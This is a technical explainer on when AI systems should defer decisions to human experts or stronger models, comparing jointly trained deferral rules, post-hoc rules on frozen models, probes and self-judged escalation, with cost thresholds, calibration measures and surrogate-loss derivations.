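# Whether a separately trained rule or the acting model should decide when an AI system defers

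## What a deferral decision is and where it can be made

An automated system defers when it hands a decision to another decider, such as a person or a stronger model, instead of making it. On online platforms, for example, software removes the obviously abusive posts and leaves the rest to human moderators. Agents built on large language models defer when they stop in the middle of a task to ask for approval or help, which is called escalation. In some designs, a separately trained rule decides which cases to defer, and someone outside the model can adjust that rule. In others, the model doing the task, called the acting model, decides.

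In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave language models loan applications like this one: an applicant wants $12,000 to consolidate debts, has held a job for five years, spends 14.3% of income on existing debt and has a credit score of 712. The model first predicted whether the lender had approved the application, then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating to a person. Agents make the same choice in much smaller steps. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an agent that calls a tool or commits a change to a codebase has chosen to act rather than ask, whether or not anyone designed that choice.

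### When deferring is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that the acting model is right about the loan. A wrong decision costs c_w, the reviewer's time costs c_l, and a right decision costs nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while deferring costs c_l every time. Deferring is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose a review costs $50 and a wrong decision costs $200, a ratio of 4. The threshold is then 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At p = 70%, acting costs $60 on average, more than the review, so the loan should go to the reviewer. At p = 80%, acting costs $40 on average, so the model should act. The threshold depends only on the ratio, and is 50% at a ratio of 2 and 98% at a ratio of 50.

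The rule dates from 1970, when Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* derived the best rejection rule for a pattern recogniser that may decline to answer, and showed how its error and rejection rates trade off. If an error has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a constant loss of c, the recogniser should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the version with a reviewer, in which 1 − c_l/c_w is the only threshold that minimises expected loss when the agent's probability estimates are exactly right.

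Their proof assumes the costs are known and fixed. It also assumes the reviewer is infallible, because the "right" answer in their model is whatever the human would have decided. Real experts make mistakes, and Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, accounts for this with a small model that can pass its task to a larger one, which succeeds with probability q. Deferring then adds an expected error cost of (1 − q) × c_w to the fee, and the threshold becomes q − c_l/c_w. With a cost ratio of 4 and an expert who is right nine times in ten, the threshold drops from 75% to 65%, so the model should defer less often when the expert is less reliable.

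A single q for all cases is still too simple. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, notes that a person may struggle with the same cases as the model. The field of learning to defer therefore compares the two case by case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a basic formulation that does not penalize using the expert's time. Under this formulation, the best rule defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that input.

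The cost of the reviewer's time isn't fixed either. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the waiting time that each deferred case adds for later ones. The formula stays the same, with this larger cost in place of c_l. If a backlog raises the cost of one more review from $50 to $100, the threshold in the loan example falls from 75% to 50%, and some applications that would have gone to a person before the backlog now skip review.

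Timing also matters when an agent can escalate at any step, because waiting one more step may bring evidence that settles whether it should. Shaikh simulated a 40-step task in which each further step carried a very small penalty. The best threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for nearly the whole task, then jumped to 75% at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive. An agent that used the last step's threshold from the start would escalate far too often.

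### What overconfidence costs

The discussion above assumes that p is known, but a deployed system has only an estimate of p or a stand-in for it, such as a confidence level that the model outputs as text. The deferral signal is whatever number the system compares with the threshold.

Suppose the signal runs 10 points too high on every loan. The system still defers below a reading of 75%, but that reading now corresponds to a true probability of 65%, which becomes the effective threshold. The system therefore acts on loans between 65% and 75% that it should have sent to the reviewer. At a true probability of 70%, acting costs $60 on average and review costs $50, so the mistake costs $10. At 65% it costs $20. An underconfident signal that runs 10 points too low raises the effective threshold to 85%, so the system sends loans to a $50 review when their expected error cost is as little as $30.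 In general, a bias of μ moves the effective threshold from the intended τ to τ − μ. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

Anyone who knows about a constant bias can correct for it by setting the threshold to 85%. But the biases that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found varied. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the estimate averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%. Across types of case, however, it ranged from 38 points too low on some of the loan data to 27 points too high on some of the Wikipedia comments that the model had to screen for toxicity, so no single shift of the threshold can correct both errors.

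Chow's rule has the same weakness because it assumes exact probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

Shaikh shows that, at the threshold where acting and deferring have equal expected loss, the extra loss per decision is at most c_w times the average gap between the estimated and the true probability. Cases where the model is confidently wrong do the most damage. In the simulation, Shaikh gave some of the failing cases the same signals as successful ones. With 30% contamination, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%, so the system asked for help less often when it needed more. The simulation was built to fit the theory, so the sizes of these effects mean little for real models, but their direction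 follows from the arithmetic.

### Calibration, AUROC and coverage

Three measures recur in work on deferral, and ten invented loans are enough to show how they differ.

| Loan | Stated confidence | Model right? | At a threshold of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | yes | acts |
| B | 94% | yes | acts |
| C | 91% | yes | acts |
| D | 88% | no | acts |
| E | 85% | yes | acts |
| F | 82% | yes | acts |
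| G | 78% | yes | acts |
| H | 70% | no | defers |
| I | 60% | yes | defers |
| J | 54% | no | defers |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. Ten loans are too few to check any one confidence level. Across all ten, though, the model's average confidence is 80% and it is right on seven, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points on average.

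AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Subtracting 10 points from every confidence in the table makes the average match the accuracy but doesn't change the AUROC.

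A signal can therefore rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* because the confidence that language models state is often on the wrong scale. Averaged over three mid-sized open-weight models, the AUROC of a single stated confidence ranged from 0.57 on law questions to 0.79 on engineering questions, so the AUROC for the invented loans is near the top of that range.

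Whether a system needs calibration or just a good ranking depends on how its threshold is chosen. Computing a threshold such as 75% from a cost ratio requires calibration. A good ranking is often enough if someone instead tries out thresholds on past cases with known answers and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. Those answers can be hard to get. Saketos and colleagues observe that a system that learns from its reviewers gets feedback only on the cases it deferred. If it becomes overconfident about some type of case, it stops deferring those cases and no longer gets the evidence that would correct it.

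Coverage is the share of cases that the acting model handles itself. At a threshold of 75%, the model handles seven of the ten loans, a coverage of 70%, and gets one of the seven wrong. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) refers to the average loss on the cases a model handles by its standard name, selective risk. Here it is one in seven. Raising the threshold to 90% cuts coverage to 30% and errors to zero. At the prices above, the 75% threshold costs $350 for three reviews and one error, and the 90% threshold costs the same for seven reviews. Acting on everything would cost $600, and deferring everything would cost $500.

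### Where to put the rejector

The rejector is the function that chooses, for each input, whether the acting model or the expert decides. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts rejectors by how much information passes between them and the predictor, its term for the acting model, at the moment of decision.

A separated rejector uses only the input and filters cases before they reach the predictor. For loans, it might hold back any application unlike those in the training data. It works with any predictor, including one already in use, and saves computation because the predictor never runs on the filtered cases. The reason for a refusal is also easy to trace. But the rejector doesn't take the predictor's mistakes into account. In practice, engineers use it almost only to catch unfamiliar inputs, so it lets through an ordinary application whose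 outcome is hard to predict.

A dependent rejector catches that borderline application because it compares the predictor's output, usually a confidence score, with a threshold. Engineers can also add one to an existing model. However, it is only as good as the score, and the arithmetic in the previous sections shows how much can go wrong with that. An integrated rejector combines prediction and rejection in one model, which has "decline" as an additional output alongside its ordinary answers. Training can then tune the two functions to each other, which can work better than either of the other arrangements. But the designer needs to know the predictor thoroughly and may have to invent a new learning algorithm for it.

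Hendrickx and colleagues treat the order of training as a separate matter. If engineers train the predictor first and the rejector afterwards, they can reuse standard methods and existing models, but they spend some of the predictor's training on cases it will never have to answer. Training both together avoids this waste but takes more computation, and changing the rejection rate later can mean retraining the whole system.

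One design in their survey, by Asif and Minhas, uses separate neural networks for the predictor and the rejector but trains them together. Training applies one penalty for wrong predictions and another for wrong rejections. Once in use, the rejector runs without using the predictor's output.

### Three meanings of "separate"

The question of whether a separate rule or the acting model should decide combines at least three others: where the system computes the decision, what trained the part that computes it, and who can change it afterwards. Four designs recur in the debate, and they differ on all three. A jointly trained rejector learns alongside the predictor. Engineers fit a post-hoc rule after the acting model is finished and leave that model unchanged. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. In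 self-judged deferral, the acting model decides in its own output whether to continue or escalate. The operator in the table is the organisation that deploys the model in a product and configures it.

| Design | Where the decision is computed | What trained it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained rejector | Often inside the predictor's own network | An objective that counts the errors of model and expert together | Mainly whoever can retrain the model |
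| Post-hoc rule | Outside the model, usually from its outputs | Cases with known answers, after the model was finished | The operator, if it runs the rule: the threshold is a setting |
| Probe | In a small classifier that reads the model's activations | Activations labelled by whether the model was right | Whoever has access to the activations: the threshold is a setting |
| Self-judged deferral | In the acting model's output | The model's general training, plus any training on when to escalate | The developer by retraining; the operator by instructions, as far as the model follows them |

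Learning to defer, in the top row, is the usual example of a separate deferral rule, but its best-known method puts the rejector inside the predictor. Mozannar and Sontag formally define two functions, a classifier and a rejector, with a training loss that covers both. They implement these by adding a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier. The system defers when the score for "defer" is at least as high as the best score for any answer. Both functions share a network, so they presumably share whatever that network has failed to learn. Only the specification remains separate. The designers set the penalty for deferring and define what counts as a good deferral. They can make the system defer more or less often by changing a parameter in the loss, but they have to retrain it each time.

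Self-judged deferral divides in a similar way. A model may output only its decision to escalate, in which case the threshold is implicit in its weights. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that such implicit thresholds differ widely even between models of one family. A model can also output a confidence estimate, which ordinary code then compares with a threshold set by the operator. That system is hard to place on either side of the debate because the signal comes from the acting model and the threshold does not.

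Shaikh argues for keeping the estimate of success separate from the threshold in any design. The estimate depends only on the model and the evidence, while the threshold depends on prices, deadlines and the quality of the expert. When prices change, the operator can recompute the threshold without collecting new labels or retraining anything. The estimate is also useful by itself, since a human overseer can read and check a log entry that gives the agent a 22% chance of being right. A model trained end to end to choose between continuing and escalating offers neither advantage by default, although training can teach it to take the cost ratio from its instructions.

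## The case for training the deferral rule jointly with the predictor

A hospital that pairs a diagnostic model with a radiologist wants as few wrong diagnoses as possible, whichever of the two makes them. Supporters of joint training argue that a deferral rule based only on the model's confidence may not minimize this total. It can send the radiologist scans that the radiologist is more likely than the model to misread, and keep scans that the model reads well but the radiologist reads better. The rule therefore has to learn how accurate both the model and the radiologist are on different scans.

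Supporters also want joint training to change how the model predicts. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, argue that a model can focus on handling easy cases well if it can rely on a person for the harder ones. Mozannar and Sontag expect the largest gains when training data or model capacity is limited. They add that an expert may have information the model never receives, for example because of privacy rules, so the model will be unable to handle some cases however long it trains.

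### The system loss and its optimal rule

Joint training needs examples with three parts: an input x, the correct label y and the expert's answer m. In Mozannar and Sontag's notation, the classifier h picks one of K labels, and the rejector r equals 1 when the system defers and 0 when it doesn't. The loss on one example is

1[r(x) = 0] × 1[h(x) ≠ y] + 1[r(x) = 1] × 1[m ≠ y]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The system scores an error when the classifier answers wrongly, or when it defers to an expert who answers wrongly. The system loss is the average over all cases. Replacing the expert's error with a fixed cost c gives back the problem that Chow solved in 1970.

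Let p_k(x) be the true probability that label k is correct for input x, and q(x) the probability that the expert is right on it. Choosing the most probable label gives a chance of error of 1 − max p_k(x), and deferring gives 1 − q(x). So the system should defer when

q(x) ≥ max p_k(x)

Even a model that is 90% likely to be right should defer to an expert who is right 95% of the time on that kind of input.

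### Replacing the error count with a smooth loss

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. An error count gives no such direction, because most small adjustments leave it unchanged and a few make it jump by one. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) note in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that minimising the system loss exactly is NP-hard even in simple settings, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error count.

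Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate trains the extra "defer" output as if it were one more label. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give a short derivation that shows why this works. With one expert, the loss on a single example can also take this form:

1[output ≠ y] + 1[m = y] × 1[output ≠ defer] − 1[m = y]

If the system outputs the right label, the total is 0, and if it outputs a wrong one, the total is 1. "Defer" is never the correct label, so deferring makes the first term 1. The last term cancels it if the expert is right and leaves it standing if the expert is wrong. That last term doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it. The other two count errors in an ordinary classification problem with K + 1 labels, and ordinary classification has a standard smooth replacement for an error, the negative logarithm of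 the probability given to the right label. Substituting it gives the surrogate:

−log s_y(x) − 1[m = y] × log s_defer(x)

The s values are the network's outputs after a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. When the expert gets an example wrong, only the first term remains and training proceeds as usual. If the expert is right, training pushes the network towards both the correct label and deferring.

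A surrogate is only useful if minimising it leads to the right decisions. This property is called consistency, and Mozannar and Sontag prove it in four steps:

1. The theorem lets the classifier and rejector be any functions at all, so the minimum can be worked out for each input separately.
2. For a fixed input, label k is correct with probability p_k and the expert is right with probability q. The average surrogate loss is therefore −(p_1 log s_1 + ... + p_K log s_K) − q log s_defer.
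3. The weights in this sum add up to 1 + q. Setting the derivative for each raw score to zero makes each output equal to its weight divided by that total, so s_k = p_k/(1 + q) and s_defer = q/(1 + q). The function is convex, so this point is the minimum.
4. Every output has the same denominator, so the order of the outputs is the order of the true probabilities. The highest label output belongs to the most probable label. The system defers when s_defer is at least as high as that output, which happens exactly when q ≥ max p_k, as the optimal rule requires.

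Two invented cases with three labels show the result.

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Expert / defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, true probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | |
| Case A, optimal outputs | 0.353 | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.412 | defers |
| Case B, true probabilities | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | |
| Case B, optimal outputs | 0.308 | 0.269 | 0.192 | 0.231 | answers with label 1 |

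The outputs are the true probabilities divided by 1.7 in case A and by 1.3 in case B. In case B, the model has only a 40% chance of being right, so a confidence threshold of 75% would send the case to the expert, even though the expert has only a 30% chance of being right.

An inconsistent loss can fail badly in practice. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a way to train a model to defer in 2018. When Mozannar and Sontag later ran their own version of it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the system almost never deferred unless the expert had mastered at least eight of the classes. The classifier's training loss kept falling towards zero while the expert's did not change, so the rejector learned to pick the classifier every time.

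### Why the classifier should adapt to the expert

Consistency alone doesn't favour joint training, because a simpler method is also consistent. An engineer can train the classifier without regard to the expert, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and defer whenever the second model's confidence exceeds the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag call this the confidence-score method. They object that the classifier never adapts to the expert, which matters when the classifier cannot fit all the data.

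An example with two groups of cases illustrates the advantage of joint training. The expert is perfect on the larger group. In part of that group, a complicated curve separates the two labels, and in another part, only the expert has the information needed to tell them apart. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the labels fairly well. The classifier can only use a straight line. If it is trained alone, it is fitted to minimize average error over all cases, and the resulting line probably suits neither group. A deferral rule added afterwards can send the larger group to the expert, but the classifier is still poor on the smaller one. With joint training, the deferral rule separates the groups with a line and the classifier can fit the smaller group, so the system does as well as any system could.

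Mozannar and Sontag simulated a similar setting 200 times, and the joint method beat the confidence-score method by 6.4 percentage points on average. It did about as well as a system that knew which group each case belonged to. They had added a parameter, α, to their loss to scale the classifier's term on examples the expert gets right, and the gain came at α = 0, where the classifier ignores those examples. At α = 1, the only value for which they prove the loss consistent, the joint method only matched the confidence-score method, because the classifier still had to fit both groups.

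Setting α to 0 can also cause bad deferrals. Suppose that on some input the classifier has an 80% chance of being right, the expert has a 45% chance, and the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the label. The classifier's term counts only the 55% of examples that the expert gets wrong, so the weight on its best label falls to 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44. The weight on deferring is 0.45, so the system defers to the expert even though the classifier is more likely to be right. The two-group example is therefore good evidence that a limited classifier should specialise, but weaker evidence for the loss with the consistency proof.

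### The first experiments

The 2020 experiments used small image and text classifiers, mostly with simulated experts. In one CIFAR-10 test, the expert was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. With all 50,000 training images, the joint system was right on 93.4% of test images and the confidence-score system on 92.5%. With only 2,000 training images, the scores were 70.1% and 62.3%, a wider gap that fits the argument about scarce data. Part of the gain came from deferring to the expert more often. With 2,000 training images, the joint system handled 36% of the test images itself, while the confidence-score system handled 73%, close to its share with the full training set.

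Another test used CIFAR-10H, which records the labels that crowdworkers gave to 10,000 of these photographs. An annotator simulated from those labels was right 95.2% of the time. The joint system reached 96.3%, and the confidence-score system reached 95.1%, which is no better than the annotator alone. But the joint system deferred on 48% of the photographs, while the confidence-score system deferred on 21%. The loss does not penalise deferring to the annotator, so the comparison favours whichever system defers more.

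Mozannar and Sontag fixed this in their chest X-ray tests by comparing systems at equal coverage. One simulated radiologist was always right on X-rays that showed support devices and 70% accurate on the rest. They measured AUROC, the chance that the system ranks a patient with a condition above one without it. Across five conditions, the joint system's best AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the confidence-score system's. The advantage shrank to between 0.003 and 0.010 when the radiologist was 70% accurate on everything, because the rejector has little to learn about an expert with no particular strengths.

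Mozannar and Sontag ranked the X-rays by the "defer" score minus the best label score, and set the coverage by deferring those above a chosen cut-off. An operator can therefore change a jointly trained system's threshold without retraining, although the system was trained for only a cut-off of zero.

The joint and confidence-score systems were almost equally accurate at classifying tweets that might contain hate speech. With an expert who was 90% accurate on all tweets, the joint system scored 93.4% and the confidence-score system 93.2%. With one of the two biased experts, the joint system was slightly less accurate. Mozannar and Sontag also measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the 90%-accurate expert, but 0.45 for the confidence-score system that combined them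 and 0.29 for the joint system. The joint system was slightly fairer than the confidence-score system with one biased expert and less fair with the other, so joint training doesn't reliably make the system fairer. But the result supports judging the system as a whole, since combining a classifier with an expert can produce a system that is less fair than either alone.

### Estimates above 100%

The consistency proof also gives a way to estimate q, the probability that the expert is right. At the optimum, s_defer = q/(1 + q), so q = s_defer/(1 − s_defer). In case A, 0.412/0.588 recovers the original value of 0.70. When s_defer is above one half, the formula fails because it gives a probability above 100%. A perfectly trained network would never produce such an output, but the softmax allows it.

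Verma and Nalisnick found that real networks often estimate the expert's chance of being right at more than 100%. On CIFAR-10, with an expert who was 75% right on five classes and guessed on the rest, this happened for 39.4% of the test images. Capping the estimates at 100% made them valid probabilities, but they still differed from the observed frequency by an average of 7.6 percentage points. The decision to defer may still be correct in such cases, but the estimate is unreliable for anyone who wants to read it or combine it with the price of a review.

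Their fix is the one-vs-all loss, which replaces the single softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions, one for each label and one for whether the expert will be right. Each question has its own loss, and its raw score g passes through its own logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which always lies between 0 and 1. At the optimum, every output equals the true probability, so case A would give 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.70 directly. The order is again correct, so this loss is consistent too. It cut the calibration gap on CIFAR-10 to 3.0 points with no loss of accuracy. One drawback is that the label probabilities may not sum to 1 while the network is imperfectly trained.

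Cao and colleagues showed that the problem arises with any consistent loss that treats "defer" exactly like another label, and not from the softmax itself. It arises because the label probabilities must sum to 1, while the expert's chance of being right is a separate quantity. They kept a softmax for the labels and used a separate formula, whose value cannot exceed 1, to estimate the expert's accuracy.

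Their experiments also showed how much unnecessary deferral the original loss could cause. On CIFAR-100, they simulated an expert who was 94% accurate on 60 of the 100 classes. The system trained with the original loss had an error rate of 18.7% and deferred 60% of the images, while the one trained with the new loss had an error rate of 19.3% and deferred 15%. When the expert could take no more than 10% of the images, the error rate rose to 59.4% with the original loss and 22.9% with the new one. The system loss doesn't measure the classifier's errors on cases that the system defers, so a specialised classifier can be very poor on them when the expert is unavailable.

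### Underfitting

Adding a penalty for the expert's time causes a different problem. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and deferring adds 0.1. The optimal rule changes only slightly, and the system should now defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least 0.1. The general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss weights each possible output by how far its penalty falls below the largest one. When the expert is wrong, deferring has the largest penalty, 1.1. The correct label has no penalty, so its weight is 1.1, while each wrong label has a penalty of 1 and a weight of 0.1. With 1,000 labels, the 999 wrong ones have a combined weight of 99.9, compared with 1.1 for the correct one.

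The correct label still has the largest single weight, so the loss remains consistent. But that weight is only slightly larger than the others, and with finite data the network often underfits, failing to learn patterns that are in the data. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, credit Narasimhan and colleagues with identifying this problem in 2022 and proposing a correction to apply after training. Some of the same researchers later built a correction into training itself.

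Having several experts can cause underfitting even when deferring carries no penalty. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extended both losses by adding one "defer" output per expert. The optimal rule compares the model with the best expert for each input. In the softmax version, the shared denominator grows from 1 + q to 1 plus the sum of every expert's chance of being right. With 20 experts who are each 70% right, the denominator in case A is 15. The outputs for labels 1 and 2 fall to 0.04 and 0.02, from 0.353 and 0.176 with one expert.

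A shared denominator also lets errors spread from one expert's estimate to another's. Verma and colleagues simulated three experts who improved steadily and a fourth who always guessed. As the three improved, the softmax system's estimate for the fourth became less accurate, while the one-vs-all system's estimate stayed good. But better calibration did not always bring better decisions, since the softmax system was more accurate in another simulation with 20 identical experts.

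Liu and colleagues measured the underfitting on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, by adding simulated specialists in different dog breeds. Going from 4 to 20 specialists raised the softmax system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0% and the one-vs-all system's from 45.8% to 66.6%, even though both systems could have ignored the extra specialists. Liu and colleagues attribute both increases to flattened outputs, but one-vs-all outputs have no shared denominator, so flattening can't fully explain the second increase. Another plausible cause is that the 20 questions about experts outweigh the questions about labels, since one network has to learn both.

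Their repair, PiCCE, credits only one expert per training example, the one the network already scores highest among those who were right. The denominator therefore never exceeds 2. On ImageNet, the error rate of PiCCE's softmax version stayed at roughly 41% to 42% no matter how many specialists they added. PiCCE also helped with real annotators. On MiceBone, an image dataset, going from two annotators to eight raised the original softmax system's error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% but lowered PiCCE's from 15.2% to 13.4%.

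### The decoupled surrogate

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that these repairs keep replacing one fault with another because classes and experts still share one set of competing outputs. Under the original softmax loss, an example that six of eight experts get right counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. Such examples are usually easy, so training concentrates on the cases where the choice between answering and deferring matters least. PiCCE removes this multiplication but lowers the score of every correct expert who isn't chosen. In a simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never selected the specialist on cases that other experts could also handle.

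Montreuil and colleagues' decoupled surrogate uses a softmax to estimate the label probabilities and a separate logistic output for each expert to estimate that expert's chance of being right. The loss is the usual classification loss plus a constant times the average of the experts' binary losses. At the optimum, the outputs equal the true probabilities, and the system compares the probability of the most likely label with the best expert's chance of being right. Each expert's output is trained only on that expert's record, so training always raises a correct expert's score. Montreuil and colleagues also prove a bound on the system's excess errors that doesn't loosen as experts are added, provided the weight per expert stays fixed.

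They tested the loss on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 and 32 simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. Accuracy stayed at about 92% for the decoupled system but fell from 86% to 78% with the loss that Cao and colleagues designed. A classifier with no experts scored 91%. On a dataset of forest types with five other models as experts, the decoupled system scored 93.4% and the classifier alone 92.9%. A perfect choice among the available models would have beaten the best single one by 9.8 points, so the decoupled system missed most of the possible gain.

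This stability has a drawback that bears on the original argument. The classifier's part of the decoupled loss doesn't contain the experts' answers, so its output layer learns as if there were no experts. They can influence the classifier only through earlier layers that both parts share. In the two-group example, the classifier is a single line with no earlier layers, so the decoupled loss would produce the same poor line as training the classifier alone. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since the classifier in the decoupled system was 90.9% accurate with 8 experts, against 91.0% for one trained without any. The remaining benefit of joint training is mainly a good estimate of each expert's ability, which may not require training the classifier at the same time. In their test with human annotators, Montreuil and colleagues froze a finished network and trained only the deferral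 system's output layers on top of it.

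## The case for adding a deferral rule to a frozen model

Most organisations that deploy a large language model cannot retrain it, so they have to fit any deferral rule around the model as it is. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, consider it impractical to adapt a model to one human expert when it has a trillion parameters and cost millions of dollars to train. They suggest instead choosing an expert who is accurate on the questions that are hard for the model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, point out that regulation, data-sharing limits or intellectual property may also restrict hospitals to using a diagnostic model in "locked" form.

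A post-hoc deferral rule is small and takes little compute to fit. Its supporters also argue that joint training adds little when the predictor is already very capable.

### Fitting the rule

An operator can fit a deferral rule to a frozen model in four steps:

1. Run the model on past cases and log its answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the expert's answer.
2. Use part of the log to fit a score that estimates how much deferring would help on each case. In the simplest version, the score is the model's own confidence and there is nothing to fit.
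3. Choose the threshold on cases that step 2 did not use, because a rule looks better than it is on the cases that shaped it. The operator might pick the threshold with the lowest total cost, or the one that sends reviewers as many cases as they can handle.
4. Keep checking the results in use, and refit the rule if the model, the cases or the experts change.

The last step is the hardest, because the operator can learn about the cases the model handles alone only by sending some of them to reviewers too. Saketos and colleagues build part of this monitoring into the rule. Their language model stays fixed, while the system uses reviewers' delayed answers to update its estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level.

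The rule can use anything the operator can observe, such as the length of the output or the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time). Operators who have the model's weights can also use its internal activations.

### When the model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) asked this question about cascades in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* In a cascade, a cheap model sees each case first and passes some of them to a more expensive one. Both models are already trained, and using the expensive one costs c. As in learning to defer with a fee, the best rule defers when

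P(expensive model right) − P(cheap model right) > c

A threshold on the cheap model's confidence leaves out the first term. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this omission does no harm if the cheap model's chance of being right ranks cases in the same order as its advantage over the expensive model. This holds, for example, when the expensive model is equally likely to be right on every case, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order.

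Three hypothetical images show what happens when it fails. The model that is cheaper to run is a generalist, and the more expensive one specializes in dogs. The third image has a random label, so neither model can do better than chance.

| Image | Generalist right | Specialist right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 60% | 95% | +35 points |
| Teapot | 40% | 10% | −30 points |
| Image with a random label | 10% | 10% | 0 |

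Without deferral, the generalist gets 1.10 of the three images right on average. Deferring the two images on which its confidence is lowest, the teapot and the randomly labelled one, reduces this to 0.80. Deferring only the terrier raises it to 1.45, but the generalist's confidence is highest on the terrier.

Jitkrittum and colleagues reproduced both failures with real image classifiers. When the second model had trained on all of ImageNet, considering the second model's confidence helped little. When it had trained on every dog image but only 2% or 4% of the others, the confidence threshold sent it too many images without dogs. The threshold also wasted deferrals on classes with random labels. A third failure came from distribution shift, a change in the kinds of cases between training and use. Both models had trained on many examples of some classes and few of others, and the larger model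 was better at classifying the rare classes once these became common.

An expert can even be worse than the acting model overall. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), BERT, a small language model, could defer to a much larger one. On one task, detecting adverse drug events in text, BERT scored 0.911 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while the larger model scored 0.765. Deferral can still help then, but only if the rule picks out the cases where the larger model does better.

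### Estimating the expert's advantage

The obvious repair is to estimate the difference between the two models' chances of being right. A cascade can't do this by running the expensive model on every case, since avoiding that expense is the reason for having a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the difference from the cheap model's output probabilities alone. They tried three training targets:

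- **Which model was right.** The target is +1 if only the expensive model was right, −1 if only the cheap one was, and 0 otherwise.
- **The difference in probability.** The target is the probability that the expensive model gave the correct label minus the probability that the cheap one gave it.
- **The expensive model's confidence.** The network predicts this number, and the rule then subtracts the cheap model's confidence.

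Only the first target suits a human expert, who normally gives an answer without a probability for each label. In the tests with dogs, random labels and distribution shift, the learned rules were more accurate than a confidence threshold at many deferral rates. These rules help little if nothing in the frozen model's output predicts the expert's errors, because the best estimate of the expert's accuracy is then a constant.

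Deferral rules can also overfit. When the second model had seen 8% of the images without dogs, its advantage was harder to predict, and a rule trained on the first target did well on its training data but poorly on new images. The rule's network had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units, so even a small rule needs testing on new cases.

A post-hoc rule can also repair the underfitting that a deferral fee causes in joint training. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) proposes a correction that leaves the fee out of training. The system learns to estimate the label probabilities and the expert's chance of error, then defers when the model's chance of error is at least the expert's plus the fee. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of error and the expert 5%. With a fee equivalent to 10 percentage points of error, the expert's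 error plus the fee is 15%, so the system defers. If the fee rises to 20 points, the sum is 25% and the model answers, without any retraining.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that this rule's loss exceeds that of the best possible rule by at most a constant times the average error in the label probabilities, plus twice the average error in the estimate of the expert. The bound holds regardless of where the two estimates come from, so an operator could combine a purchased model's probabilities with a separate estimate of its own reviewers. Their other method freezes the label scores and trains only the "defer" score, with the fee included.

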